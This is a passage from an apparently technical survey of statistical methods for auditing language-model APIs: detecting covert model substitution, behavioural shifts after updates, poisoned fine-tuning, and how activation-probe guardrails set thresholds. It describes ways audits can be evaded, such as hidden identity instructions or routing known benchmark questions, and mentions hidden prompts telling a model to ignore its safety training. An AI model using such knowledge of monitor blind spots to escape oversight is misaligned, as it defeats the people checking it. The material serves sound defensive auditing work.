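| Asking the model what it is | Text | Models named their family or developer, but rarely gave their size or precision correctly |
| MMD test | Text from the endpoint and a reference | Almost no power when 20% of answers came from a quantized model |
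| Benchmark scores | Text and known scores | Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% on general knowledge, and its 8-bit version 77.8% |
| Word-for-word comparison, always taking the likeliest token | Text and weights | Honest copies failed too, because outputs from APIs and local copies never matched exactly |
| Comparison of log-probabilities | Log-probabilities and weights | The strongest signal, though the values varied with hardware and software |

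A style classifier can still catch a cruder substitution. Cai and colleagues note that in earlier work, the same kind of classifier told models from different families apart with about 98 percent accuracy. Asking a model for its name is easier to defeat, since a provider can add a hidden instruction to claim another identity. A provider can also defeat benchmarks by recognising well-known questions and sending only those to the genuine model.

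### Following an endpoint from hour to hour

An auditor without access to the weights can still use log-probabilities by comparing an endpoint's current values with its past ones. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send the prompt "x" and request a single output token and the log-probabilities of the most likely tokens. These values fluctuate even when nothing has changed, because a server processes many requests at once and the other requests in a batch can slightly affect the calculation.

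The method therefore compares averages. If aᵢ is the average log-probability of token i in the earlier sample and bᵢ is its average in the later one, the statistic for n tokens is

S = (|a₁ − b₁| + … + |aₙ − bₙ|) / n.

Suppose three tokens have averages of −0.50, −1.20 and −3.00 before and −0.52, −1.15 and −3.05 after. Then S = (0.02 + 0.05 + 0.05)/3 = 0.04. A permutation test then checks whether 0.04 is larger than the usual fluctuation would produce.

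Log-probabilities carry far more information than sampled words. If an update lowers the probability of one word from 70 to 69 percent, an auditor who only counts words would need about 33,000 replies from before the update and as many from after it to detect the change with 80 percent power at the 5 percent level. The word's log-probability falls from −0.357 to −0.371, which an auditor can detect from a few replies if the value varies little across repeated requests.

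To measure sensitivity to such small updates, Chauvin and colleagues built TinyChange, a benchmark of 58 altered versions of each of five open models. They fine-tuned some versions on as little as one example, deleted some of the weights in others, and added random noise to the rest. Log-probability tracking reached an AUROC of 0.915 and Model Equality Testing 0.670, where AUROC is the probability that comparing the original with an altered version gives a larger statistic than comparing the original with itself.

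At the prices of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, hourly monitoring for a year would cost about $0.14 with log-probability tracking and $146 with Model Equality Testing. These figures correspond to one reply per prompt per hour, so collecting ten new replies to each prompt for a test would take ten hours. Log-probability tracking is cheaper mostly because it uses one very short prompt instead of 25 longer ones, and one token of output instead of 50.

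The low cost allowed Chauvin and colleagues to follow 189 endpoints hourly for more than four months. They identified 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models. They reported a change when S was above 1 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. This rule is cautious, but it doesn't use p-values and has no stated false-alarm rate. They had no confirmed record of changes to compare with their results. When they asked providers about some earlier suspected changes, two didn't reply and two declined to give details, though one of them, Nebius, said it made changes regularly.

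The main limitation is access to log-probabilities. Only 23 percent of the endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues could reach on OpenRouter, a marketplace for hosted models, returned them.

### Prompts where two tokens tie

Text alone can be almost as sensitive if the auditor chooses the right prompts. A language model gives each possible next token a score, called a logit, and turns the logits into probabilities using a setting called temperature. If two tokens' logits differ by d, the token with the higher logit is e^(d/T) times as likely as the other at temperature T, so lowering the temperature increases this ratio.

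Suppose two tokens tie for most likely, and a small update raises one token's logit by 0.01. At a temperature of 1, that token's share of the pair's probability rises from 50 to 50.25 percent, which is very hard to notice. At a temperature of 0.001, the odds in its favor become e¹⁰, or about 22,000 to 1, so the model now chooses it nearly every time. Most prompts have no tie. If the leading token's logit is ahead by 2 before the update and 1.99 after it, the model gives the same answer both times at low temperature, and the auditor can't detect the update.

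The second study by Chauvin and colleagues calls prompts with a tie border inputs. It proves that almost any small change to the model's weights becomes ever easier to detect with a border input, and ever harder with other prompts, as the temperature approaches zero. Exact ties should almost never occur among real numbers, but computers round the logits, which can create ties. The fluctuations that interfere with log-probability tracking can also make a near-tie go either way.

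An auditor can find border inputs using only the API's text output. The auditor sends many very short prompts, each three times, at the lowest temperature and keeps those that produce more than one answer. Chauvin and colleagues found at least one border input on 73 to 78 percent of 131 commercial endpoints, depending on how many prompts they tried and whether they included endpoints that only worked with extra reasoning tokens.

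In its simplest form, the test rejects the null hypothesis if a token appears in only one of the two samples, old or new. If two tokens are equally likely, three new replies to one prompt will all be the same by chance a quarter of the time, so the false-alarm rate is about that high even with a large reference sample. With eight replies, it falls below 1 percent.

The experiments used three replies to each of five prompts and measured how much the frequencies had changed, instead of rejecting at the first missing token. This gave an AUROC of 0.90 on an expanded version of TinyChange, and hourly monitoring cost $2.20 a year. The best competing text-only method reached 0.61 at the same price.

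Chauvin and colleagues also monitored 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One matched the public changelog of the provider Together AI, which had redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different 14-billion-parameter model. As in the earlier study, the researchers used a fixed cutoff to identify changes and did not state its false-alarm rate.

Border inputs are specific to one model, so an auditor may have to find new ones after each change. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that uses the same prompts throughout. Every few hours, the monitor sends 800 requests for very short answers, embeds the answers, and compares them with a baseline using energy distance, which is closely related to MMD. A permutation test produces a p-value each time, and the monitor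 accumulates the evidence with e-values. After an alarm, the latest answers become the new baseline.

In controlled tests, the monitor detected a new model family, a new version, quantization and a change of serving software at the first check after the change. It needed 18 checks to detect a drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6. An alarm on a commercial endpoint in December 2025 led the provider, Parasail, to confirm that it had switched hardware suppliers after a machine failed.

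All the p-values since the last alarm share one baseline, so an unlucky baseline could cause extra false alarms, just as an unlucky calibration set can with a betting monitor.

### When only some requests go to a substitute

A provider can also send a fraction ε of requests to a cheaper model with distribution R and answer the rest honestly. The endpoint's distribution is then

Q = (1 − ε)P + εR.

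Putting this into the formula for MMD gives

MMD²(P, Q) = ε² MMD²(P, R).

With 10 percent substitution, the squared distance is one hundredth of its value under full substitution. At 20 percent it is one twenty-fifth, which helps explain why the MMD test had almost no power at that level in Cai and colleagues' comparison.

Zhu and colleagues designed the rank-based uniformity test for such mixtures. The auditor needs a local copy of the claimed model. For each prompt, the auditor requests one answer from the API, generates 100 answers locally, and scores them all. The score depends on where each token in the answer ranks among the local model's most likely next tokens. If the API's answer scores above 37 of the 100 local answers and ties with none, its rank is 0.37.

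When the endpoint serves the claimed model with the same settings, these ranks are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The Cramér-von Mises test checks this by sorting the ranks and adding up their squared distances from evenly spaced values. The ranks of a substitute's answers tend to cluster near 0 or near 1.

Zhu and colleagues' test uses each prompt only once, so the auditor can send ordinary questions that a provider would struggle to recognise as an audit. With 100 API requests, it covered 100 prompts, while the MMD test covered ten and collected ten answers to each.

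They varied the share of answers from a substitute model between 0 and 100 percent and averaged the power over that range. The results against 4-bit versions of the claimed model were as follows.

| Model | Rank-based test | MMD test |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.39 | 0.21 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.64 | 0.63 |

For 8-bit versions of Gemma and Mistral, the rank-based test averaged 0.05, the same as a test with no power at the 5 percent level. Hidden instructions telling the model to ignore its safety training were much easier to detect, with averages of 0.86 to 0.90. The averages include cases where the provider replaces every answer, so the chance of catching a provider that replaces only a few is lower than these averages.

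### Honest providers also differ

The tests so far assume that an endpoint serving the advertised model uses the same settings as the reference. But providers choose different temperatures, and some exclude unlikely words or penalize repetition. Some also add a system prompt, which is a set of instructions placed before the user's message. These choices change the distribution of replies, and providers often don't document them. A test against a single reference can therefore reject an endpoint even when it serves the advertised model.

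The null hypothesis should then be that the replies come from the claimed model under some legitimate combination of settings. Gao and colleagues used a composite null of this kind to allow for 16-bit and 32-bit weights, but this one covers many more combinations. It protects honest providers from false alarms but reduces power, because a dishonest provider's replies only have to resemble those from one legitimate combination.

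In *API-TAIL*, Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) try to recover some of that power. A change of settings tends to make all the replies slightly more or less likely under the claimed model, while partial substitution adds a few replies that are very unlikely under it. Their method has three steps.

It begins by running each reply through a local copy of the claimed model. The surprisal of a token is minus the logarithm of its probability. If the model gave a token a 1 percent chance, its surprisal is about 4.6. For token t, write sₜ for the surprisal, Hₜ for the surprisal the model would expect on average at that point, and σₜ² for its variance. The score for the whole reply is

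z = Σ(sₜ − Hₜ) / √(Σσₜ²).

If the model wrote the reply at the assumed temperature, z should be roughly normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

API-TAIL then adjusts that temperature by trying values from 0.30 to 1.80 and keeping the one at which the whole batch's scores sum to nearly zero. This removes much of the shift that an honest provider's settings would cause, including some of the effect of penalties and system prompts.

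Finally, it counts the replies whose score is still above 3. To set the threshold, Mei and colleagues generated replies locally under 16 to 19 legitimate combinations of settings, depending on the model and the length of the replies. For each combination, they simulated honest audits and found the 95th percentile of the count. They used the largest of these percentiles as the threshold, so the false-alarm rate is at most about 5 percent for every combination they tested. In one case the threshold was 5 out of 200 replies, so six replies scoring above 3 would raise an alarm. If 10 percent of the replies were substituted, about 20 of the 200 would come from the substitute model.

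Without a temperature adjustment, the threshold had to allow for every legitimate temperature, and power against the main substitutes fell to zero for three of the four combinations of model and reply length.

Mei and colleagues tested the method on endpoints for Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B. Short replies had at most 30 tokens and used a fixed temperature. Long replies had up to 400 tokens and used the provider's default settings. On 26 ordinary honest endpoints, the false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9 percent. With 200 requests and 10 percent substitution, the power for Qwen was as follows.

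| Substitute for Qwen3.8-27B | Short replies | Long replies |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3.6-27B from another provider | 0.33 | 0.69 |
| Qwen3.6-27B from the developer's platform | 0.42 | 0.00 |

For Gemma, power was at least 0.89 in all six settings, and API-TAIL's power was at least 0.69 in 13 of the 16 settings overall. The hardest substitute to detect was Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release of the claimed model. When it came from the developer's platform and gave long replies, power never rose above 0.07, even with 400 requests and 25 percent substitution. The same model from another provider was much easier to detect. Perhaps the platform's default settings exclude unlikely words, which would leave few replies surprising enough to count.

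The older tests did worse once Mei and colleagues recalibrated them to tolerate the same legitimate settings. On short replies, Model Equality Testing and the rank-based test had zero power against the main substitutes at a 10 percent substitution rate. A version of Model Equality Testing closer to the original, with ten replies per prompt, also had zero power against two substitutes for Qwen at rates up to 25 percent. The comparison didn't include the long replies on which API-TAIL usually did best.

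The simulated dishonest endpoints took their honest replies from a local copy of the model with default settings. A real provider might combine a substitute model with unusual settings, and the reported statistical power doesn't cover that case.

The result of an audit also depends on which settings the auditor considers legitimate. When Mei and colleagues removed five combinations with penalties from the list, the false-alarm rate for the Qwen developer's own endpoint rose to 27 percent on short replies. Another endpoint openly added its own system prompt, and API-TAIL flagged it in 79 percent of audits with short replies and 99 percent with long ones. These flags count as false alarms only if the customer was paying for the model with that prompt rather than the model alone.

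### Auditing closed models

Zhu and colleagues' test and API-TAIL both need a local copy of the claimed model, so outsiders can't use them on closed models such as Claude and GPT. An auditor can instead collect reference answers from the developer's own API. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach to check relays, which are companies that resell access to other companies' models.

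One audit asks the model to pick from a short list, such as letters, numbers or colours. Models differ in which options they pick most often, even when the prompt requests a random choice. The audit asks five such questions 50 times each and compares the answer frequencies with those in 1,000 stored answers per question from the reference model. A chi-squared test, which compares observed counts with expected ones, gives a p-value for each question, and another formula combines the five p-values.

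Miao and colleagues tested every ordered pair of 16 models, including closely related ones, and found a high detection rate when one model fully replaced another. For the four claimed models in their cost study, an audit cost between $0.003 and $0.048 and was correct more than 99.5 percent of the time. For each claimed model, that accuracy is an average over 15 substitutes and only one endpoint that served the claimed model itself, so the false-alarm rate could be almost 8 percent even if the audit detected every substitute.

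Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, present IRIS, which asks for random numbers or strings and estimates the share of requests that go to a substitute. IRIS counts answers that would be unusual for the claimed model. If α is the share of unusual answers from the claimed model, q the share from the substitute and f the share from the endpoint, the estimate is

ε = (f − α) / (q − α).

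For example, if α is 2 percent, q is 62 percent and f is 20 percent, the provider is sending about 30 percent of requests to the substitute. On commercial models, IRIS detected 30 percent substitution with an average power of 0.85 and a false-alarm rate of 1.7 percent. These figures cover only pairs of models that differed clearly enough during calibration. Without reference answers from the substitute, q is unknown, and the method can give only a lower bound on ε.

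Miao and colleagues found that changing an endpoint's configuration could cause these audits to reject equality even when the model was the same. *AgentProv* (2026) argues that text is a less reliable basis for comparison because providers use different system prompts, so it gives a model a task and compares which software tools it chooses. Its MMD test rejected equality for all 630 pairs of model versions in the evaluation.

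Even without substitution, providers rarely serve a model in exactly the same way. When Zhang, Zhang and Qin compared providers that offered the same model, IRIS flagged 14 of 15 pairs. They attribute this to quantization and differences in low-level software. A rejection can therefore be correct even if no one acted dishonestly, and it doesn't show whether the difference matters to users.

Hardware can provide more direct evidence of which model is running. A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a processor that can certify which program and weights it has loaded. When Cai and colleagues ran Llama 3 8B on an Nvidia H100 chip with 64 simultaneous requests, this protection reduced the number of tokens produced per second by less than 3 percent. The customer still has to trust the chip's manufacturer instead of the API provider, and the provider has to agree to offer the certificate.

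## How can a harmful change in behaviour be told from a harmless one?

Almost any update changes the distribution of a chatbot's replies a little, so with enough data a test will reject the null hypothesis of no change, whether or not the change matters. Suppose an update raises the share of replies that begin with "Sure" from 10 to 10.5 percent. A test of equality at the 5 percent level needs about 58,000 replies from each version to detect this with 80 percent power, and a service with a million requests a day collects that many in under two hours.

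A useful test must therefore do more than check whether two sets of replies differ. The operator can score each reply for the behaviour of interest, such as toxicity, and set a tolerance for small differences, or estimate an effect size, which measures how large a change is.

### Tolerating small changes

The test in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) sends each prompt to the original model and the updated one, and a scoring function gives each reply a number between 0 and 1. The null hypothesis is that the distance between the two models' score distributions is at most ε, a tolerance that the operator chooses.

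The test is a betting game. A small neural network φ, trained on earlier replies, turns each score into a number between −q and q, where q is less than 1/2. Each prompt then multiplies wealth by

(1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)) / e^ε.

Training makes φ high for scores typical of the original model and low for scores typical of the updated one, so wealth can grow if the two models differ. Richter and colleagues define the distance between the models to match the game, as the largest average of φ(b) − φ(b′) that any network of the permitted kind can achieve. If this distance is at most ε, the numerator averages at most 1 + ε, which never exceeds e^ε. Wealth then does not grow on average, and by Ville's inequality an alarm at a wealth of 20 has a lifetime false-alarm rate of at most 5 percent.

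For example, suppose a toxic reply scores 1 and any other reply scores 0, and the toxic share rises from 2 to 10 percent. If q is 0.35, the best φ for measuring the distance is 0.35 for a non-toxic reply and −0.35 for a toxic one, so the distance is 0.7 × 0.08 = 0.056. With a tolerance of 0.02, wealth is multiplied by 1.67 when only the updated model's reply is toxic, by 0.29 when only the original model's reply is toxic, and by 0.98 otherwise. If the two models' replies are independent, wealth reaches 20 after roughly 290 prompts. A rise from 2 to 4 percent would give a distance of 0.014, within the tolerance, and wealth would tend to shrink.

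Richter and colleagues prove that the test eventually detects any change above the tolerance if the network learns to bet well enough for wealth to keep growing. This condition can fail for changes only slightly above the tolerance. If the tolerance in the same example is 0.04, the distance of 0.056 exceeds it, but even the best bet typically loses about 1 percent of wealth per prompt.

The researchers tested the method by fine-tuning three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on unsafe replies, saving ten copies (checkpoints) of each at successive stages of training. The Perspective API scored the replies for toxicity. With no tolerance and up to 2,000 prompts, the test detected even the Llama 3 checkpoints closest to the original in almost 80 percent of runs. When both sets of replies came from the same original model, the false-alarm rate stayed below 5 percent for all three models.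 When compared with itself, one of ten corrupted checkpoints set off an alarm in 8 percent of runs, but that was only two runs out of 24.

Richter and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama 3 on five groups of ordinary tasks, such as mathematics and turning code into text, which made the model more toxic. The most toxic version, whose training included detecting stereotypes, was more toxic than a model deliberately trained to refuse less. To choose a tolerance, they measured how far the original model's scores moved when they changed its temperature and other sampling settings. With the tolerance set to that distance, 0.0038, the test caught all five versions in every run. It caught each version less often as the tolerance approached that version's estimated distance from the original. These estimates are rough, because for some corrupted checkpoints they kept rising as the network received more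 data.

A second experiment measured translation quality with BLEU, which scores overlap with reference translations. Llama 3 8B scored 0.168, and 0.177 when the prompt included worked examples. The distance between these two sets of scores was the tolerance. The multilingual model Aya 23 8B scored 0.297, and the test flagged it in nearly all runs after only 100 prompts. The rejection was correct, but the change was an improvement. An operator who cares only about deterioration could restrict φ to bets that win when scores get worse.

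The choice of tolerance can also hide a large change. Worked examples raised the BLEU score of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 from 0.079 to 0.121, so the same rule gave a much larger tolerance. The test then raised no alarm in ten comparisons with a larger Aya model, although that model's score of 0.123 was more than 50% higher than Llama's score without examples.

The method needs a score. Random noise in the score slows detection but does not invalidate the test. Behaviours such as deception are harder to test for because nobody has a reliable way to score them from a prompt and a reply. Richter and colleagues also warn that the test is not designed to find backdoors, which are harmful behaviours that appear only after a rare trigger.

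### How much variation is harmless?

*Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025) presents distribution-based perturbation analysis, which tests whether a change to the prompt or the model alters the answers. The method compares the meaning of answers, so it doesn't require a score for any particular behaviour. It draws k answers before the change and k after, and embeds them all. "Targeted radiation therapy is suggested" and "We suggest targeted radiation therapy" should get similar embeddings, though they have little in common when compared word by word.

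The similarities between pairs of original answers form the null distribution, which shows how much the answers vary without any change. The similarities between original and new answers form the alternative distribution. The effect size is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two distributions, which is zero when they are identical and has a fixed maximum. A permutation test then gives a p-value by shuffling the answers rather than the similarities, because two similarities that involve the same answer are correlated.

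The method doesn't compare the new answers with each other, so it can miss some changes. Suppose a model answers a question "yes" half the time and "no" half the time, and after an update always answers "yes". Two original answers match half the time, and so do an original answer and a new one. The null and alternative distributions are therefore the same, and the test has almost no power even though the model has stopped saying "no". An MMD test would detect the update because it also compares the new answers with each other, and these now always match.

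Rauba and colleagues first applied the method to a medical question, adding an instruction to answer in a particular role. Medical roles such as doctor or nurse should make little difference, while roles such as comedian or child should change the answers. For GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, none of the four medical roles had a significant effect. Of the four other roles, two had a significant effect for GPT-4 and three for GPT-3.5. Llama 3.1 8B shows the same pattern in their results, although Rauba and colleagues conclude that smaller models lack it. Gemma 2 9B shows the opposite, with significant changes for three medical roles and none of the other roles. Nine models and eight roles make 72 tests, so three or four would be significant at the 5 percent level by chance alone.

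The effect sizes are hard to interpret without the p-values. An effect size of 0.24 was significant for Gemma in one role but not for GPT-3.5 in another. Small samples from the same distribution differ by chance, so the divergence is above zero even when nothing has changed.

In another case study, the researchers changed patients' records and asked models for advice about heart disease. The advice should depend on relevant changes, such as a cholesterol level that moves the patient into a different risk group, but not on irrelevant ones, such as a new name. The best model gave significantly different answers after relevant changes but rarely after irrelevant ones. Phi-3 did best when the operator allowed significant differences for 1 percent of irrelevant changes, and Mistral 7B did best at 5 percent. A significant difference after a new name may mean that the model really treats the two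 patients differently, which the audit is meant to find, rather than that the test made an error.

Acharyya, Priebe and Helm (2025), in *Testing for LLM response differences*, deal with irrelevant alterations by including them in the null hypothesis. They asked Llama 3 8B whether the statistician "RA Fisher" was great, then asked again about "R.A. Fisher". With 168,700 answers to each question, the model said yes 87 percent of the time in one case and 95 percent in the other, so a test of equality rejects overwhelmingly. (In their figure, the second question also asks whether he was "a great man", so the dots may not explain the whole difference.)

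The null hypothesis is that the model's probability of answering yes to the new question lies within the range produced by harmless rewordings of the old one. The user decides which rewordings count as harmless. The test samples m of these rewordings, runs each through the model r times, and estimates each one's probability of a yes. It rejects the null hypothesis only if the estimate for the new question differs from the estimate for every sampled rewording by more than a threshold ε.

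Suppose the rewordings' probabilities are spread evenly between 0.4 and 0.6, and ε is 0.05. If the new question's probability is anywhere in that range, a random rewording has at least a 25 percent chance of falling within 0.05 of it. The chance that all m rewordings miss is then at most 0.75ᵐ, which is below 10 percent when m is at least 9. This calculation assumes we know each probability exactly, so r has to be large too.

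The experiment used about 70 rewordings, which added titles, spelled out Fisher's first name or changed "statistician" to "biostatistician". The test greatly reduced rejections caused by the dots. It still had high power when the question called Fisher a eugenicist, and some power for "geneticist" when the budget was large enough. But the theory guaranteed a false-alarm rate of 10 percent only with a budget of at least two million answers. Generating the full set of responses for a single yes-or-no question cost about $200 and took 100 hours on one H100 chip. The theory also assumes that the rewordings' probabilities are evenly spread, which they were not.

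The principle is easier to apply than the full test. An operator can reword prompts in ways that shouldn't matter, measure how much a behaviour score changes, and use that amount as the tolerance for an update. Richter and colleagues used a change in sampling settings in a similar way.

### Estimating errors without labels

Sometimes the harm is wrong answers that nobody checks as they come in. Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, train a second model, the error estimator, to predict the size of the main model's error on each input. They calibrate it on labelled data so that most inputs it flags have large errors. The null hypothesis is that the share of large errors, averaged over the time since deployment, stays within a tolerance of its original level.

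Suppose large errors occur on 10 percent of the calibration data. The estimator correctly flags 7 percent of all inputs and wrongly flags another 2 percent, for a total of 9 percent. After deployment, it flags 20 percent. If wrong flags are no more common than before, at least 18 percent of the new inputs have large errors. The monitor raises an alarm when a lower bound like this exceeds the original error rate by more than the tolerance plus an allowance for sampling error. Its false-alarm guarantee depends on the assumption about wrong flags, which nobody can check without labels.

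The estimator can be inaccurate as long as it ranks most large errors above small ones. In simulated shifts on four tabular datasets, such as house prices and bicycle hire, the estimators explained only 10 to 26 percent of the variation in errors. The monitor still detected 83 percent of harmful shifts, and 11 percent of its alarms were false. A simpler monitor that tracked the average estimated error detected 67 percent, and 41 percent of its alarms were false. These results are not strictly comparable, because a shift counted as harmful for each monitor if that monitor would have raised an alarm given the true errors. On US census data, with shifts between states and years, the first monitor detected only 48 percent of harmful shifts, though only 2 percent of its alarms were false.

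The calculation leaves out large errors that the estimator doesn't flag. All monitoring without labels has a limit of this kind. Suppose a health chatbot correctly answers 98 percent of questions about adult doses but only 60 percent of those about infant doses. If questions about infants rise from 5 to 30 percent of dose questions, the error rate rises from 3.9 to 13.4 percent. A monitor that counts topics would put both kinds under "doses" and record no change. Any statistic that has the same distribution for both kinds of question would also stay the same when the mix shifts, so a test based on it can't have more power than its false-alarm rate.

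A more detailed statistic, such as an embedding, might separate the two kinds of question and trigger an alarm. But it would trigger the same alarm if the chatbot answered every question about infants correctly. The unlabelled prompts are identical in the two cases, so they can't show whether the shift is harmful.

### Adding a confidence signal

Monitoring the model's confidence is a partial remedy. If the chatbot is less confident when answering questions about infants' doses, its average confidence will fall as those questions become more common. Amoukou and colleagues note that any number correlated with error could replace their estimator, such as how close a well-calibrated classifier's probability is to 0.5.

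*Suitability Filter* (Pouget, Yaghini and colleagues, 2025) builds a test for classifiers from such signals. A logistic regression fitted to labelled data uses features of the classifier's output, such as its highest class probability and its entropy, to estimate the probability that each prediction is correct. The average of these probabilities on new, unlabelled data estimates the classifier's accuracy on that data.

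The suitability filter reverses the usual null hypothesis of no change. Its null hypothesis is that accuracy on the new data is lower than on the test data by more than a margin m, and it declares the classifier suitable only if the evidence rejects this. Otherwise the result is inconclusive. Suppose estimated accuracy is 90 percent on the test data and 88 percent on the new data, with a margin of 3 points. If the standard error is 1 point, 88 is only one standard error above the limit of 87, so the result is inconclusive. With four times as much data, the standard error is half as large, and the same estimate is two standard errors above the limit, which is enough to declare the classifier suitable. An ordinary test of no change rarely raises an alarm when there is too little data, so an operator can avoid alarms by collecting less. The reversed test removes this incentive because the operator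 needs enough data to get the classifier approved.

Pouget and colleagues ran about 29,000 experiments on classifiers of satellite images, online comments and cell images. On the satellite images, the filter detected every drop in accuracy of more than 3 percentage points. But its error guarantee covers the estimated accuracy, which equals the true accuracy only if the predicted probabilities are calibrated on the new data. Pouget and colleagues point out that calibration is impossible to ensure without assumptions about how the new data differ, such as that the new users are a subgroup of the old ones. An operator can also widen the safety margin after occasional checks against real labels.

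If the chatbot is 98 percent confident about infants' doses but right only 60 percent of the time, a confidence signal will not reveal the errors. In free text, a low token probability may also reflect a choice between two good wordings rather than doubt about the answer.

*When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) introduces CALD, which uses a different sign of uncertainty for models that classify rows of a table. CALD briefly retrains part of the model to contradict its own predictions on a new batch while still classifying a small labelled set correctly. If the model is confident in its predictions on the new batch, this tends to cause errors on the labelled set. If it is uncertain, it can do both more easily, and CALD raises an alarm. On 14 datasets, CALD matched or outperformed other methods on harmful shifts and raised fewer false alarms on harmless ones. The theory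 behind it covers only severe shifts, and its conditions did not hold on any of the ten benchmarks where Nguyen and colleagues checked them. They also used known shifted data to choose the learning rates for the main comparison, so their false-alarm guarantee doesn't apply to those results.

### Looking inside a fine-tuned model

Fine-tuning can make a model harmful in ways that rarely show in its replies. *CANARY* (Parekh, 2026) studies models whose training data included a small share of harmful medical advice. Its method, which needs access to the weights, runs 10 to 30 unlabelled prompts through the base model and the fine-tuned one and subtracts one set of middle-layer activations from the other. It then splits the difference into features using a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents activations with a small number of active features. The method discards features that mostly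 reflect writing style and sums the squares of the remaining values to give a score. A score well above that of a clean fine-tuned model suggests contamination.

On Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, the scores separated contaminated from clean training perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.000 even when only 1 percent of the examples were harmful. Training on a harmless legal persona or on random tokens gave an AUROC of about 0.5, so the scores were not just detecting that the model had been fine-tuned. Parekh found no harmful output until contamination reached 7.5 percent, even with a method that exaggerates the differences between the two models. But the output test seems to have used only 30 prompts, and 30 harmless replies can't rule out a harm rate of 9 percent.

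The paper's abstract gives the perfect AUROC at 1 percent contamination for four architectures, but the detailed results at that level cover only Qwen. At 5 percent contamination, the AUROC was at least 0.95 for three of the four architectures but only 0.82 for SmolLM2-1.7B. An attacker who fine-tuned Qwen with a low-rank adapter, a small add-on to its weights, also lowered the AUROC to between 0.82 and 0.86.

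CANARY has no established false-alarm rate for whole models yet. Parekh sets the threshold at two standard deviations above the clean average, which gives a rate below 2.5 percent if the scores follow a bell curve. The AUROC appears to compare scores on individual prompts, but an operator needs to know how much clean fine-tuned models differ from one another. A conformal p-value would address this. A new model that scored higher than all of 19 clean fine-tuned models would have a p-value of 1/20. Training 19 clean models is feasible at half a billion parameters but expensive for a large model, and someone has to vouch that they are clean. The method also requires a base model that the operator trusts.

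### Letting the auditor choose the next case

Labels are expensive when people have to judge the answers, and testers usually look for problems where they have already found some. They may stop after 20 cases or continue to 50, depending on the results so far. An ordinary p-value is invalid when testers choose cases and decide when to stop in this way. In *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) replace it with a betting test that remains valid under these practices.

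The null hypothesis is that the system has no failure mode. More precisely, its average score is at least q in every group that makes up at least a certain share of inputs, such as 5 percent. Before each case, the auditor picks a group and bets that the system does worse there. Suppose q is 83 percent and the auditor bets on an accuracy of 63 percent. A correct answer multiplies wealth by 0.63/0.83, or about 0.76, and a wrong one by 0.37/0.17, or about 2.18. At an accuracy of exactly 83 percent, the average multiplier is

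0.83 × 0.76 + 0.17 × 2.18 ≈ 1,

and at any higher accuracy it is lower. If the null hypothesis is true, this holds for whichever group the auditor chooses next, so past results can guide the choice without making the game favourable. If the auditor finds a group with 58 percent accuracy, wealth reaches 20 after about 18 cases.

The auditor may choose any group but must draw cases from it at random, because an auditor who picked individual questions that the model is known to get wrong would win bets against any imperfect system.

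Zhou and colleagues tested the method on a language-model system that extracts social information, such as housing problems, from clinical notes. The system agreed with human annotators 88 percent of the time overall, but between 58 and 100 percent depending on the category. With q at 83 percent, a test of the overall average would have found nothing wrong. An automated auditor retrained a set of neural networks after each label to predict where the system would fail, and it learned to concentrate on the weak categories without being given the categories. The most powerful version of the test adjusted the size of its bets to the predicted failure rates and spread its initial wealth over many starting times, since the auditor needs a while to find a weak group.

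Failing to find a fault doesn't prove there is none, so Zhou and colleagues add a second test for passing the audit. Its null hypothesis is that the auditor's strategy will settle on a failing group within a budget of m cases. They prove that, until the budget runs out, no valid test can reject this hypothesis with more power than its false-alarm rate, because the auditor might still succeed. From case m onward, the test bets that the groups the auditor selects are performing well enough.

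How much evidence a pass provides depends on the auditor. In simulations on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, Zhou and colleagues made a model worse at chemistry. An auditor who knew where the weakness was could expose it with 15 to 25 cases, but auditors who followed a plan fixed in advance often missed it, and the model passed. These passes were statistically correct because the null hypothesis concerned those auditors' strategies, but anyone who took them as evidence that the model had no weakness would be misled.

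The same test can check an update if the operator sets q slightly below the old model's score. The updated model has to meet this standard in every group, so the old model must have met it in every group too. Otherwise, an alarm may be due to a weakness that existed before the update.

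## What happens to a guardrail when the model beneath it is updated?

The tests in the previous section compare a model's replies before and after an update. An update that passes these tests can still break a guardrail that uses the model's activations instead of its text, because the activations can change a lot while the replies stay much the same.

### Probes with frozen thresholds

An activation probe is a small classifier that takes a model's activations at one or more layers as input. The simplest kind is linear. If x is the list of activations for a prompt, the probe's score is

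s = w · x + b,

where the weights w and the offset b come from training on labelled harmful and benign prompts. The guardrail flags the prompt if s reaches a threshold T.

Probes add little computation because they reuse activations the model already produces. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) found that their best probes detected requests for help with cyberattacks about as well as a separate language model did, with less than a ten-thousandth of the computation. Google has since put such probes into public versions of Gemini.

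Developers often set the threshold T from benign data. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) allowed their probe to flag at most 5 percent of benign validation examples. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a probe on Claude Sonnet 4 with its threshold set to refuse 0.1 percent of ordinary chatbot conversations.

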